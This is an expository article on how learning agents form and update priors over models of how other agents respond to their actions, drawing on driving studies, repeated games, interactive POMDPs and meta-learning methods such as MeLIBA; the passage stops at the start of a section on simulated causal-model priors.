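# Learning priors over environment models to predict how another agent responds to one's actions

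## The problem of predicting another agent's response

An agent that shares its environment with other agents has to predict how they will respond to its actions. Suppose a driver is waiting to turn onto a main road as another car approaches. If she waits, the other driver will almost certainly drive past. If she edges forward, he may brake and let her out, but he may also be looking at his phone, or see her and keep going anyway. Before she acts, she needs a separate prediction of his response to each option.

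A self-driving car needs to predict how other drivers will respond to its own moves. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A planner that forecasts traffic without considering its own next move must keep clear of every path the other cars might take. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka point out in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (2022) that this makes the planner overcautious, especially where cars have to negotiate with one another. Other planners try to influence how drivers respond. At the intersection in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), whichever car reaches the crossing line first has the right of way, and the autonomous car chooses its path partly to persuade the human driver to let it go first.

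Drivers also differ in ways that nobody outside the car can see. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a robot car models of an attentive and a distracted driver, and let it act to find out which kind it had met. At an intersection, it inched forward because, according to the models, an attentive driver would slow down and a distracted one would not. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove against it in a two-dimensional simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a phone game. On average, the car assigned a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when drivers were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted. Its estimates were more accurate when it probed than when it only watched. A small study of young drivers in a simulator is weak evidence about real roads, and the researchers concede that probing might change the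 driver's behavior, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive.

### The other agent as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns to maximize its total reward, where reward is a number it receives as it acts. The agent's environment is everything outside it that determines what it observes and what reward it gets. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far.

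Under these definitions, the environment can include other agents. The waiting driver does something, or nothing, and then observes the other car braking, just as she would observe the traffic lights changing. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024) take this view explicitly in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. In their examples, the environment includes physicians who choose treatments and a manager who orders stock, as well as biology and the weather.

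An environment model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the learner's action. When another agent is present, part of the environment model describes how that agent acts, given what has happened and what the learner did. This part is the response model. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, write it as P(a_j | H), the probability that agent j takes action a_j after history H. Because H can include the learner's own past actions, the formula can represent a response to them. The rest of the environment model covers things such as the grip of the road or, in a game, the rules and payoffs.

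Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* that treating the whole environment as one unknown, rather than separating the other agent from the rest, mixes up several sources of randomness and makes learning harder. The driver at the junction already knows how brakes work, so when a stranger approaches, she only needs to learn about the stranger.

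Some models of another agent predict its actions without predicting how it responds to the learner. Albrecht and Stone trace opponent modelling to the beginnings of game theory, and their classical example is "fictitious play", which Brown introduced in 1951. Each player predicts the other's next move from the frequencies of the other's past moves. Because these frequencies are not conditioned on what the predicting player did before each move, the prediction is the same whatever that player is about to do. A driver who reasoned this way might learn that seven in ten cars drive straight on at her junction, but not whether edging forward changes that proportion. To learn that, she needs a model that includes her own behaviour among its inputs, as in Zintgraf and colleagues' example of an agent that decides whether to cooperate based on how often the others have cooperated.

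The learner seldom knows which response model is right, so it can hold several and assign each a probability. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking account of its observations, and its posterior is the set it assigns afterwards. When each model describes one possible kind of agent, those kinds are called types. The attentive and distracted drivers in the experiment of Sadigh and colleagues are two types. The prior matters more here than in many learning problems because encounters are short. The driver will see this stranger do perhaps two or three things, so most of what she predicts about him must come from what she already believed about drivers.

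### Observing an action and choosing it

The question "What will he do if I edge forward?" has two readings, which can have different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference with a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms. Someone who sees the needle fall should therefore expect a storm, but someone who opens the case and pushes the needle down to the same place has no more reason to expect one than before. Air pressure is a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes two events correlated although neither affects the other.

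The notation for this difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(storm | low reading) is the probability of a storm given that one observes a low reading. P(storm | do(low reading)) is the probability of a storm if one intervenes to set the reading low. Bareinboim and colleagues define the second quantity as the probability in an altered system, where the chosen value replaces the mechanism that normally determines the action and all other mechanisms stay the same. For the barometer, this means cutting the link from the air pressure to the needle and keeping the link from the air pressure to the storm.

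The gap between the two quantities can reverse a decision, as a clinic example in the same introduction shows. Patients' ages are rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth, those at 0.8 or above, and treatment B to everyone else. Treatment A cures patients whose age is below 0.4. The cut-off for treatment B is lower by an unspecified amount; we use 0.1 here, so B cures only patients below 0.3.

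| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients observed to receive it | 0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery if everyone is made to receive it | 40% | 30% |

Treatment A is better at every age where the choice matters. It looks useless in the clinic's records because the physicians give it only to people whom neither treatment would cure. An agent that used the top row to predict the effects of its own choice would prescribe the wrong treatment to everyone.

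An agent's free choices need not be interventions, as the encyclopedia article explains. Suppose the experimenter looks up the air pressure and then freely sets the needle to match. The needle and the storm will still be correlated. Setting the needle breaks the correlation when the setting does not depend on the pressure, and freedom in the ordinary sense does not guarantee that. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, states the corresponding condition for a learner. The observed and interventional forecasts coincide if, given the history, nothing hidden influences both the action and what comes next. Records of how other people acted often fail this condition. Newcomb's problem, where another agent has already predicted what the learner will decide, raises a different difficulty for this condition.

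Tang and colleagues applied the distinction to driving. In their simulation, a human car travelling at 8 metres per second and a robot car travelling at 5 are each 15 metres from the point where their paths meet. Both normally follow a standard driving model, in which the car that would reach the point sooner has priority and the other slows down. The robot car's planner evaluates an aggressive plan to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. If the planner treats that path as something it has observed, it predicts that the human car will always yield and the two will never collide. When the robot car carries out the plan, the human car sometimes fails to yield, and when it does yield, it starts braking much later than predicted.

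The forecast goes wrong for the same reason as the clinic's records. In ordinary driving, the slower car tends to speed up when the other has already begun to hold back, so its acceleration is partly a sign that the other car is yielding and only partly the cause of it. Tang and colleagues say the faulty forecast describes a driver who knows the robot car's plan in advance, whereas a real driver can react only to what the car has done so far. The planner in the experiment with the eight drivers explicitly assumed, as an approximation, that the human knew the robot's next few moves. The faulty forecast still scores better on recorded traffic, because the recorded cars were reacting to each other.

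The newer learned simulators, which their builders call world models, have not removed the difficulty. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) return to a car turning left across traffic, where waiting, creeping and accelerating each change how other road users respond. They argue that even if a simulator accepts any of these actions as input and produces a plausible video of what follows, this does not establish how the world would respond to an action that nobody took.

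### A repeated game with two possible opponents

A junction has too many moving parts for exact calculation, but a repeated prisoner's dilemma keeps the feature that matters. Two players meet for many rounds. In each round both choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or to defect, and each then sees what the other chose. The learner's reward depends on the two moves:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
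|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the learner earns a higher reward by defecting whatever the other player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. The other player cannot react until the next round, so defecting can hurt the learner only if the other player treats it worse in later rounds, which may not happen.

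The learner knows the payoffs, so it is uncertain only about how the other player will respond. It considers two models of that response, and in both the other player's move depends at most on the learner's move in the previous round.

| Probability that the other cooperates | After the learner cooperated | After the learner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unconditional model | 0.9 | 0.9 |

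Under the responsive model, the other player copies the learner's last move nine times in ten. Under the unconditional model, it cooperates nine times in ten whatever the learner does. Albrecht and Stone would class both as fixed behaviour, because the rule that produces the other player's moves does not change, even though the moves can vary from round to round. The learner assigns each model a prior probability of 1/2.

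Neither model contains a hidden common cause of the two players' moves, so within each model the column for defection can serve directly as a forecast for do(defect), without the kind of correction the clinic's records needed. But the learner does not know which row it is in. The rows give identical forecasts as long as it cooperates, and differ only about the round after a defection. Before it gives up a reward of 3 for a chance of 5, the learner has to predict what the other player will do next if it defects.

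## The models that the prior ranges over

In the repeated game, the learner weighs only two response models, each with its response probabilities already specified. A practical prior has to range over a larger set of models. The choice of set determines which responses the learner can predict, how much it can infer about new situations from one observation of the other agent, and how much computation each prediction takes.

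### A separate frequency for each state

The plainest response model gives the other agent a fixed probability of each action in each state. A state is a description of the present situation, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. The learner does not know these probabilities, so its prior has to spread over all their possible values. A common choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one positive number, n_v, for each action v, and these numbers behave like counts of actions that the learner saw before the interaction began. If the learner then sees the other agent take action v in a state k_v times, its forecast for that state becomes

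P(next action is v) = (n_v + k_v) / (N + K),

where N is the sum of the starting counts and K is the number of actions the learner has seen in that state.

Suppose the learner starts the repeated game with one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection, and keeps a single record for all rounds. Its first forecast of cooperation is 1/2. After ten rounds in which the other player cooperates nine times, the forecast is (1 + 9)/(2 + 10), or 0.83. With starting counts of 50 and 50, the same ten rounds would move it only to 0.54.

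The prior can also include knowledge of the game. Albrecht and Stone describe a 2011 poker program that first computed an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The program's initial models of its opponents followed this equilibrium, and it then shifted them towards the action frequencies it observed.

Models of this class can express any behaviour that depends only on the current state, and each update takes one addition. But every state has its own independent Dirichlet distribution, so an observation in one state does not change the forecasts for any other. Seeing a driver brake at ten metres teaches the learner nothing about what that driver will do at fifteen. Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, attribute the independence assumption to "computational convenience rather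 than scientific insight". One remedy is to make several states share a single distribution, but the forecast is then identical in all of them, which is too rigid for a driver who should behave differently at different distances.

### Responses to recent moves

A model can represent a response only if its state includes what the learner did. In the repeated game, two records are enough, one for rounds after the learner cooperated and one for rounds after it defected. The responsive and unconditional models both belong to this class. Models with a longer memory can represent more kinds of players, such as one who forgives one defection but not two in a row.

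A longer memory, however, requires many more distributions. Albrecht and Stone point out that a model that looks back over n observations, each with m possible values, needs up to m^n of them. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a memory of one round needs 4 distributions and a memory of five rounds needs 1,024. In a game of a hundred rounds, the learner would never see most of the possible five-round histories. But if the memory is too short, the model misses whatever the other agent is reacting to.

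Several early systems chose the memory automatically. A method from 2005 counted actions after every subset of the most recent events and used the subset that gave the most certain forecast. Another, from 2014, looked for the shortest memory whose forecasts stayed close to those of the longest one. Other researchers replaced the table of histories with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of internal states as the game goes on. Two states are enough to represent a player who defects forever after the learner's first defection, however long ago that defection was. But learning a suitable automaton is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

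None of these counting methods, by itself, gives a useful forecast for a history the learner has never seen. Case-based methods handle new histories by using a similarity function to find the most similar recorded situations and combining what the other agent did in them. The forecasts are only as good as the similarity function, which in robot soccer might compare the positions of the ball and the players.

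### A few parameters shared across states

A driver who reacts slowly does so at every distance and speed. A response model can represent this with a few parameters that govern behaviour in all states. Each setting of the parameters is one type, and the prior is a distribution over the settings.

In the repeated game, the other player can be modelled with a single parameter r, the probability that they copy the learner's previous move. Suppose the learner has always cooperated and the other player has cooperated in nine of ten rounds. The table compares three priors, which all start with one imaginary observation of each kind in every record.

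| What the prior assumes | Forecast of cooperation if the learner last cooperated | Forecast of cooperation if the learner last defected |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency for all rounds | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A separate frequency after each of the learner's moves | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| One copying probability, r | 0.83 | 0.17 |

All three fit the ten rounds equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one. They still predict different responses to a defection, and those differences come entirely from the prior. The shared parameter lets the learner make a confident forecast about a situation it has never seen, but that forecast is the worst of the three if the other player cooperates nine times in ten whatever happens.

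Hoang and Low tested shared parameters on a junction problem inspired by a near-miss between two driverless cars at the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. Both cars move on a grid of cells five metres square. Each car has six possible positions and five possible speeds, from 0 to 4 metres per second, so there are 6 × 6 × 5 × 5 = 900 states. In each step, the learner's car speeds up or slows down by 1 metre per second, or keeps its speed.

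The other car follows a driver model that Gipps published in 1981. Four of its parameters are unknown to the learner: the driver's acceleration a and braking rate d (each between 0.5 and 3 metres per second squared), his reaction time τ (0.5 to 2 seconds) and his imperfection σ (0 to 1). The prior is uniform over these ranges. From the driver's current speed S and the distance D between the cars, and with d as a positive number, the model calculates a safe speed:

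v_safe = S + (D − τS) / (S/d + τ)

The driver aims for the lowest of v_safe, S + a and the maximum speed of 4. His next speed is random, between that target and σa below it, but never below zero.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 4 metres per second, five metres from the learner's car, with a braking rate of 2. If his reaction time τ is one second, his safe speed is 4.3, so he still aims for 4. If τ is two seconds, his safe speed is 3.25, so he slows down. Seeing him slow down is therefore evidence of a long reaction time, although a large imperfection could also explain it. The forecast for every other state uses the same τ. At 3 metres per second and the same distance, for example, the safe speed is 3.8 if τ is one second and 2.7 if it is two.

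The learner still only needs to record how often it saw each action in each state. The posterior weight of a parameter setting is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to each action seen so far. Each count now affects the forecasts for all 900 states. With independent Dirichlet priors, the learner would have to estimate five speed probabilities separately for each state, and a simulation of 100 steps cannot visit much more than a ninth of the states.

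The car lost 1 point for every step, gained 50 for crossing the junction and lost 250 for a collision. Hoang and Low drew 100 sets of driver parameters from the prior's ranges and ran 20 simulations against each. They compared their car with three others. One was given the driver's true parameters, and another assumed that every driver had the average value of each parameter. The third used BPVI, a method from 2003 that keeps an independent Dirichlet prior for each state. Hoang and Low's car scored significantly better than the BPVI car and the average-driver car, and it closed roughly half the gap between the average-driver car and the one given the true parameters. They attribute the remaining gap mainly to their car driving slowly at first, until it had learned enough about the driver.

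Hoang and Low attribute BPVI's loss to its inability to transfer what it learned from one state to another. That is plausible given the number of states, but BPVI also plans less far ahead, and the experiment does not separate these two possible causes. Hoang and Low ran a further test on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game in the previous section. Each opponent's move depended on both players' moves in the previous round, with probabilities drawn from independent Dirichlet distributions. BPVI's prior was therefore correct, and it still lost. The new learner also had a correct prior at the junction, since every test driver came from the ranges it covered. The junction experiment therefore did not test how the car would cope with a driver whom the four parameters cannot describe.

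The richer prior also makes planning harder. The number of functions needed for an exact solution grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps planned. Hoang and Low used an approximation that runs in polynomial time and does most of its computation before the interaction starts.

### Agents with goals and beliefs of their own

Gipps's model computes a new speed from distances and speeds without representing what the driver wants or what he expects the other car to do. Interactive POMDPs, a framework from 2005, add both. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly and has to act on the probabilities of the possible states. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the state to include a model of the other agent as well as the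 physical situation. The learner then updates its probabilities for both together.

Some models in the framework are simple rules, such as fixed frequencies or a finite automaton. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call these subintentional. An intentional model gives the other agent beliefs, preferences and abilities, and assumes that it chooses the best action given these. The other agent's beliefs can include beliefs about the learner, including what the learner believes about the other agent's beliefs, and so on. To update an intentional model, the learner first works out what the other agent would have done if the model were right, then what that agent would have observed and how its beliefs would have changed. The learner's actions affect the other agent only through what that agent can observe, because the framework rules out direct control of another's mind.

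One example is a game with two doors. The learner loses 100 points if it opens the door with a tiger behind it and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen for a growl, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With one step left, the learner should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes it 85% sure, and two growls from the same side make it 97% sure.

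Now a second agent plays at the same doors, and whenever either agent opens one, the tiger moves to a random side. If the second agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer informative, and the learner is again only 85% sure where the tiger is. The learner also hears creaks, which indicate with 90% accuracy whether the other agent opened a door, and which one. A learner that treats the other agent as noise has to discount all old growls at a fixed rate. A learner with an intentional model can also reason that an agent that has just heard two growls from the same side will probably open a door soon. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that plans based on such models are never worse than comparable plans that treat the other agent as noise, and are usually better.

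Intentional models also generalize further than the other classes considered so far. The forecast comes from solving the other agent's decision problem, so it extends to any situation where that problem is defined, even one nobody has seen. This method assumes that the other agent is rational, and people often are not.

The computation required grows steeply with each layer of belief. Infinitely nested beliefs correspond to functions that no computer can calculate, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a finite level. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent models them as level-0 agents or simple rules, and so on. With M models at each level, a learner at level l has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Solving even one POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard, a class for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm, and with an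 infinite horizon no algorithm solves every case. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) adds that the beliefs may have infinitely many dimensions and that the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the planning horizon. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), a method from 2014 found good plans for an agent that faced four others when the problem had no special structure to exploit.

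A learner that reasons to a finite level may also fail to predict an opponent who reasons one level deeper. In practice, a few levels may be enough. Albrecht and Stone report a 2004 study that fitted a model of nested reasoning to a large collection of human play and found an average depth of 1.5. In later experiments with artificial agents, going deeper than two levels brought no significant benefit.

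### Every computable environment

Each of these classes leaves something out, but a prior can instead include every environment model that a computer program could run and give simpler models more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind for prediction in the 1960s, and Marcus Hutter later built a theoretical reinforcement-learning agent, AIXI, around it. The weight of a model μ is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the model's probabilities. A model whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the other model's weight. Other agents need no special treatment, because the program computes their behaviour as part of the environment.

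This prior generalizes by favoring simpler models, but simplicity does not always single out one model. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, "copy the learner's last move" and "always cooperate" both fit the history perfectly, and both have short programs. Which one gets more weight depends partly on the programming language used to measure length.

No computer can calculate the prior exactly. Finding K(μ) requires knowing which shorter programs produce the probabilities of μ, but some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A computer can approach the right value from below by running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that have produced the observations so far, but it can never determine how much is still missing. An agent that used the exact prior would also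 be uncomputable, so it would lie outside the class of environments it considers. This becomes a problem when two such agents interact.

### When the prior is wrong

A badly chosen prior may leave out the model that describes the other agent, or give it so little weight that the learner acts on wrong forecasts for too long.

Evidence can correct a low weight. Suppose the learner gives the responsive model a prior probability of 1/1,000, and the other player is in fact responsive. Each time the learner defects and the other player defects in the next round, the odds on the responsive model rise ninefold, because that reply has a probability of 0.9 under the responsive model and 0.1 under the unconditional one. Three such replies raise the responsive model's probability to 0.42, and a fourth raises it to 0.87, which is late in a game of six rounds. Sometimes the learner never sees this evidence.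 If it gives the unconditional model too little weight, it may keep cooperating and never reach a round in which the two forecasts differ.

The general method is type-based reasoning, in which the learner has a list of possible behaviours for the other agent, called types, and updates the probability of each according to how well it predicted the agent's actions. The types can come from an expert, from an analysis of the game or from records of earlier play. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) prove that if the other agent keeps one type throughout, the list contains that type and every type on it has a positive prior, then the learner's forecasts of future play eventually become arbitrarily close to the truth. In their experiments, the choice of prior could still significantly affect long-term payoffs, and the size of the effect depended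 on how far ahead the learner planned.

The learner can forecast accurately without identifying the other player's type. In one example, the other player cooperates as long as the learner does. After the learner defects, the other player switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. Once it has switched, the learner can forecast all its later moves, but those moves provide no further evidence about its type.

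The posterior can't be used to detect that the true type is missing, because the probabilities of the listed types add up to 1 however badly they all fit. Suppose the learner cooperates for twenty rounds and the other player defects in ten of them. Both models in the repeated game predict two defections on average, and under either one the chance of ten or more is about 7 in a million. But both models assign the same probability to what the other player did, so each keeps its probability of 1/2.

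An agent that switches between types can cause the same problem, even when each type is on the list. Albrecht and colleagues describe a player who is randomly assigned one of two types in each round, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once both actions have appeared, each type has a likelihood of zero because it rules out one of them, and the posterior is undefined. Adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them solves this case but creates errors in others. For example, if the player always plays A and the alternative type plays A and B equally often, the posterior probability of the true type converges to 2/3 instead of 1.

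A learner can sometimes perform well even if its list omits the other agent's true type. Albrecht and Stone describe a 2011 system for a pursuit game on a grid that did so, provided that its list contained sufficiently similar types. But the learner needs some way to detect when no type on its list is close to the true one.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a statistical test for this purpose that checks a type without comparing it with others. For every past round, the learner draws an action at random from the type's forecast, which produces an artificial record of what such an agent might have done. It then scores the real and artificial records by how well they fit the forecasts. One of the scores divides the forecast probability of each round's action by that of the most likely action in that round, then averages the results.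 The learner generates more artificial records, typically 50, to see how much the scores vary by chance. It rejects the type if the real record would be too unusual for an agent of that type, with a p-value below 0.01. It can then look for a new model or choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best, such as defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, with agents whose action probabilities changed at random and did not depend on earlier moves. The hypothesis was right in half of the interactions. With most combinations of scores, the test was correct nearly all the time. A score based only on overall action frequencies did badly when the hypothesis was wrong, because the frequencies of any two such agents become the same over many rounds.

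They then tried the test on agents that adapted to the other player's moves, in 78 different two-player games. The test still seldom rejected a correct hypothesis, but its accuracy on wrong ones was mixed. Some of these agents followed decision trees, in which each branch corresponds to something the learner might do. If the hypothesis was wrong only about branches that the learner's play never reached, the test could not detect the error. In the repeated game, for example, a learner that always cooperates could test the unconditional model against a responsive player for 10,000 rounds and find nothing wrong with it. Accuracy improved significantly when the learner chose its moves at random, because it reached more of the tree. Accuracy remained fairly low for agents that ran on neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities.

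## Learning the prior from earlier experience

In the repeated game, the learner gave the responsive and unconditional models a probability of 1/2 each only because there were two of them. A learner that has played before can base its prior on the players it has met. If 16 of the 20 earlier players were responsive, the next one probably is too.

### A population of agents

A hierarchical Bayesian model builds this reasoning into the prior by adding a level. Each agent's parameters, such as its type or its probability of forgiving a defection, are drawn at random from a population. The learner does not know what the population is like, so it holds a prior over the population too. Every encounter then changes its beliefs about the agent it meets and, more slowly, about agents in general.

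Suppose the learner starts with one imaginary player of each type. After it meets 16 responsive players out of 20, its prior probability that the next player is responsive is (1 + 16)/(2 + 20), or 0.77. The probability it assigns to that player cooperating after the learner defects falls from 0.50 to 0.28. This assumes that the learner defected against the earlier players often enough to find out their types.

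Earlier encounters also show how much agents differ from one another, which determines how quickly the learner should reach a conclusion about a new one. Suppose a player forgives if he cooperates in the round after the learner defects. In a polarized population, nearly every player forgives almost always or almost never, while in a uniform one, every player forgives about half the time. The previous section's imaginary counts can represent both populations, with 0.1 of each reply for the polarized one and 10 of each for the uniform one.

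| Population | Forecast of forgiveness for a new player | Forecast after he has forgiven once |
|---|---|---|
| Polarized | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.52 |

If the learner starts out thinking the two populations equally likely, one act of forgiveness raises its forecast that the player will forgive again to 0.72. Suppose instead that it has already defected twice against each of ten players, and nine of them each replied the same way both times. Identical replies have a probability of 0.92 in the polarized population and 0.52 in the uniform one, so the odds on the polarized population rise to 27 to 1. If an eleventh player then forgives once, the learner predicts with probability 0.90 that he will forgive again.

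### Why a network with memory approximates Bayesian prediction

These calculations are easy because someone has already described the two populations mathematically. When nobody can write a formula for how agents differ, researchers can train a neural network on many agents so that it learns to predict a new one from a few observations. This is called meta-learning. The network needs a memory, which it updates after each observation.

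Each training step starts by drawing an agent at random from the population. The agent plays, and the network predicts the agent's next action from the history so far. The loss is −log q(a | h), where q(a | h) is the probability the network gave to the action a that the agent took after history h. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss.

Among all the training encounters that begin with the same history h, some proportion P(a | h) continue with action a. The average loss for that history is

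−Σ P(a | h) log q(a | h),

summed over the possible actions, and it is smallest when q(a | h) equals P(a | h). But P(a | h) is also the Bayesian forecast. If θ stands for the type of agent, then

P(a | h) = Σ P(a | h, θ) P(θ | h),

summed over types, so the forecast averages what each type would do, weighted by the posterior probability of that type. The prior in this calculation is the training population.

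A network can match the forecast from Bayes' rule without having to represent the types of player it faces. Suppose a learner defects twice against each of 1,000 players, half of them responsive and half unconditional. After the first defection, 50 responsive and 450 unconditional players cooperate. Of those 500, 5 responsive and 405 unconditional players cooperate again after the second. When a player has cooperated after one defection, the network therefore minimizes its loss by forecasting a 410/500, or 0.82, chance that the player will cooperate after another. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because cooperation after one defection makes the unconditional model 90% likely, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

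A real network only approximates this forecast, and only if it has enough capacity and training and its memory keeps what matters about the history, such as the number of replies of each kind. The training data must also include the relevant histories. If nobody in the data ever defected twice in a row, training doesn't determine the network's output for that case. Whoever chose the learner's moves during training must also have based them on the history alone. If they already knew the other player's type, their moves would reveal it and confound the network's forecasts.

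*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) compared such a network with exact Bayesian calculation. Its agents moved around an 11 × 11 grid, each with fixed probabilities of moving in each of four directions or staying put. These probabilities were drawn from Dirichlet distributions, with different starting counts for different "species" of agent. With a count of 0.01 for each of the five actions, an agent does nearly the same thing every time, and after one observed action, the exact Bayesian probability of a repeat is 0.96. With a count of 3 for each action, it is only 0.25.

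The researchers trained each network on 1,000 agents of one species and showed it up to ten past actions of each agent. The networks' forecasts came close to the Bayesian ones. Another network, trained on a mixture of predictable and erratic species, learned a prior that covered both kinds and adjusted its forecasts to the kind that the observed actions seemed to come from. It was doing hierarchical inference, although nobody had programmed it to. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not find this surprising, given earlier general results about inference and meta-learning.

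### From watching to playing

In the same work, the network also predicted agents that pursued goals. One part summarized an agent's past episodes, another summarized the current episode so far, and a third used both summaries to make a forecast. Each agent preferred one of four objects, but a fifth of the agents were penalized so heavily for moving that they usually took the nearest object. One past episode was often enough to tell the agents apart. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, the network predicted that it would do so again, but the forecast was less certain if the agent had taken the nearest one.

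The researchers then trained the network on 120 agents that were themselves neural networks, and tested it on 120 others. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The network inferred each agent's kind from its past behavior. Among the agents without memory, it also distinguished left-hand from right-hand wall-followers, a difference the researchers had not known about. In further tests, it learned to predict the behavior of agents that held false beliefs because an object had moved while they could not see it.

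Each of these agents was alone on its grid, and the network only watched. It learned a prior over how agents behave, but took no actions that they could respond to. Zintgraf and colleagues adopted the distinction between an agent's lasting character and its present state of mind for a learner that interacts with other agents, which they call MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents).

MeLIBA trains a learner in games with other agents, drawing new ones from a population for each game. An encoder network uses the history to update a belief about two hidden variables for each agent. The permanent variable, m, represents what stays the same about the agent, such as its strategy. The changing variable, m_t, represents what the agent keeps track of, such as how often the learner has cooperated so far. The belief about each variable is a normal distribution, specified by a mean and a variance.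 A second network, the decoder, predicts the agent's future actions from the two variables.

At each step t, training increases the quantity

E[log p(future actions | m, m_t)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_(t−1)),

where q_t is the current belief and E is the average over that belief. The first term rewards accurate predictions of what the other agent will do in the rest of the game. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief has moved from the previous one, so the second term discourages a change of belief that does not improve the predictions. Before the first observation, each variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

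The learner's policy is a third network, trained to maximize reward, that takes the game state and the means and variances as input. The full objective is in principle the expected reward plus a weighted sum of the prediction terms, but Zintgraf and colleagues alternated between optimizing the reward and the prediction terms, and used the reward to train only the policy. The encoder therefore learned about the other agent only by predicting that agent's actions.

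The policy receives the variances, so it can act differently when the belief is uncertain. An earlier method, LIOM, gives its policy a random sample from the belief. If the belief assigns two types equal probability, a sample represents only one of them, and the policy cannot distinguish this case from one in which that type is certain.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tried MeLIBA on the game of Chicken, in which two cars drive at each other. If both swerve, each driver gets 1 point, and if neither does, each loses 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. The learner played 13 rounds against one of three opponents, which swerved only after the learner had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The best policy is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves, which shows its type. From then on, the learner swerves just often enough to make the opponent swerve next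 and then drives straight, which earns an average of 4, 2.7 or 2 points a round, depending on the opponent, compared with 1 if both always swerve.

MeLIBA learned this policy. Its permanent variable separated the three opponents within a step or two, while the changing variable tracked how many times the learner had swerved. Without the changing variable, performance dropped, because the remaining model could not represent an opponent that counts swerves. LIOM did much worse still, probably because its policy received only samples. But RL², a network with memory that learns from reward alone and never predicts the opponent, solved the game as quickly as MeLIBA did.

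The second test, Treasure Hunt, was a cooperative game of 100 steps on a 10 × 10 grid. The learner and its partner collected coins of different colors and carried them to matching banks. The reward was 0.1 for picking up a coin, 1 for delivering it to the right bank, and −1 for taking it to the wrong one. Two of the possible partners each collected a single color, and the third alternated between colors. A good learner works out which coins its partner will go for and collects the others.

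| Method | Average score in Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|
| MeLIBA | 10.1 |
| MeLIBA without the changing variable | 10.0 |
| LIOM | 10.2 |
| RL² | 7.7 |
| One fixed policy for all partners | 1.3 |

Here, learning to predict the partner clearly helped. The researchers could read the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's hidden variables, but less reliably from RL²'s memory. The changing variable and the full belief made no difference, even though one partner alternated between colors. Zintgraf and colleagues explain that a permanent variable could store the last coin collected, which was enough to predict the next one.

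The evidence for each part of MeLIBA therefore comes from one small game. In both games, the test opponents also came from the same three types as the training opponents, so the prior was correct by construction. The other agents forget everything between games, and Zintgraf and colleagues leave the case of agents that keep learning for future work. For games with people, they suggest training on imitations of human players.

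### Priors made of simulated causal models

MeLIBA learns how other agents respond by playing thousands of games. A learner that has only records of what other agents did instead needs a prior over the causal processes that could have produced those records. The direct way to learn this prior is to simulate many such processes and train a network on the results.

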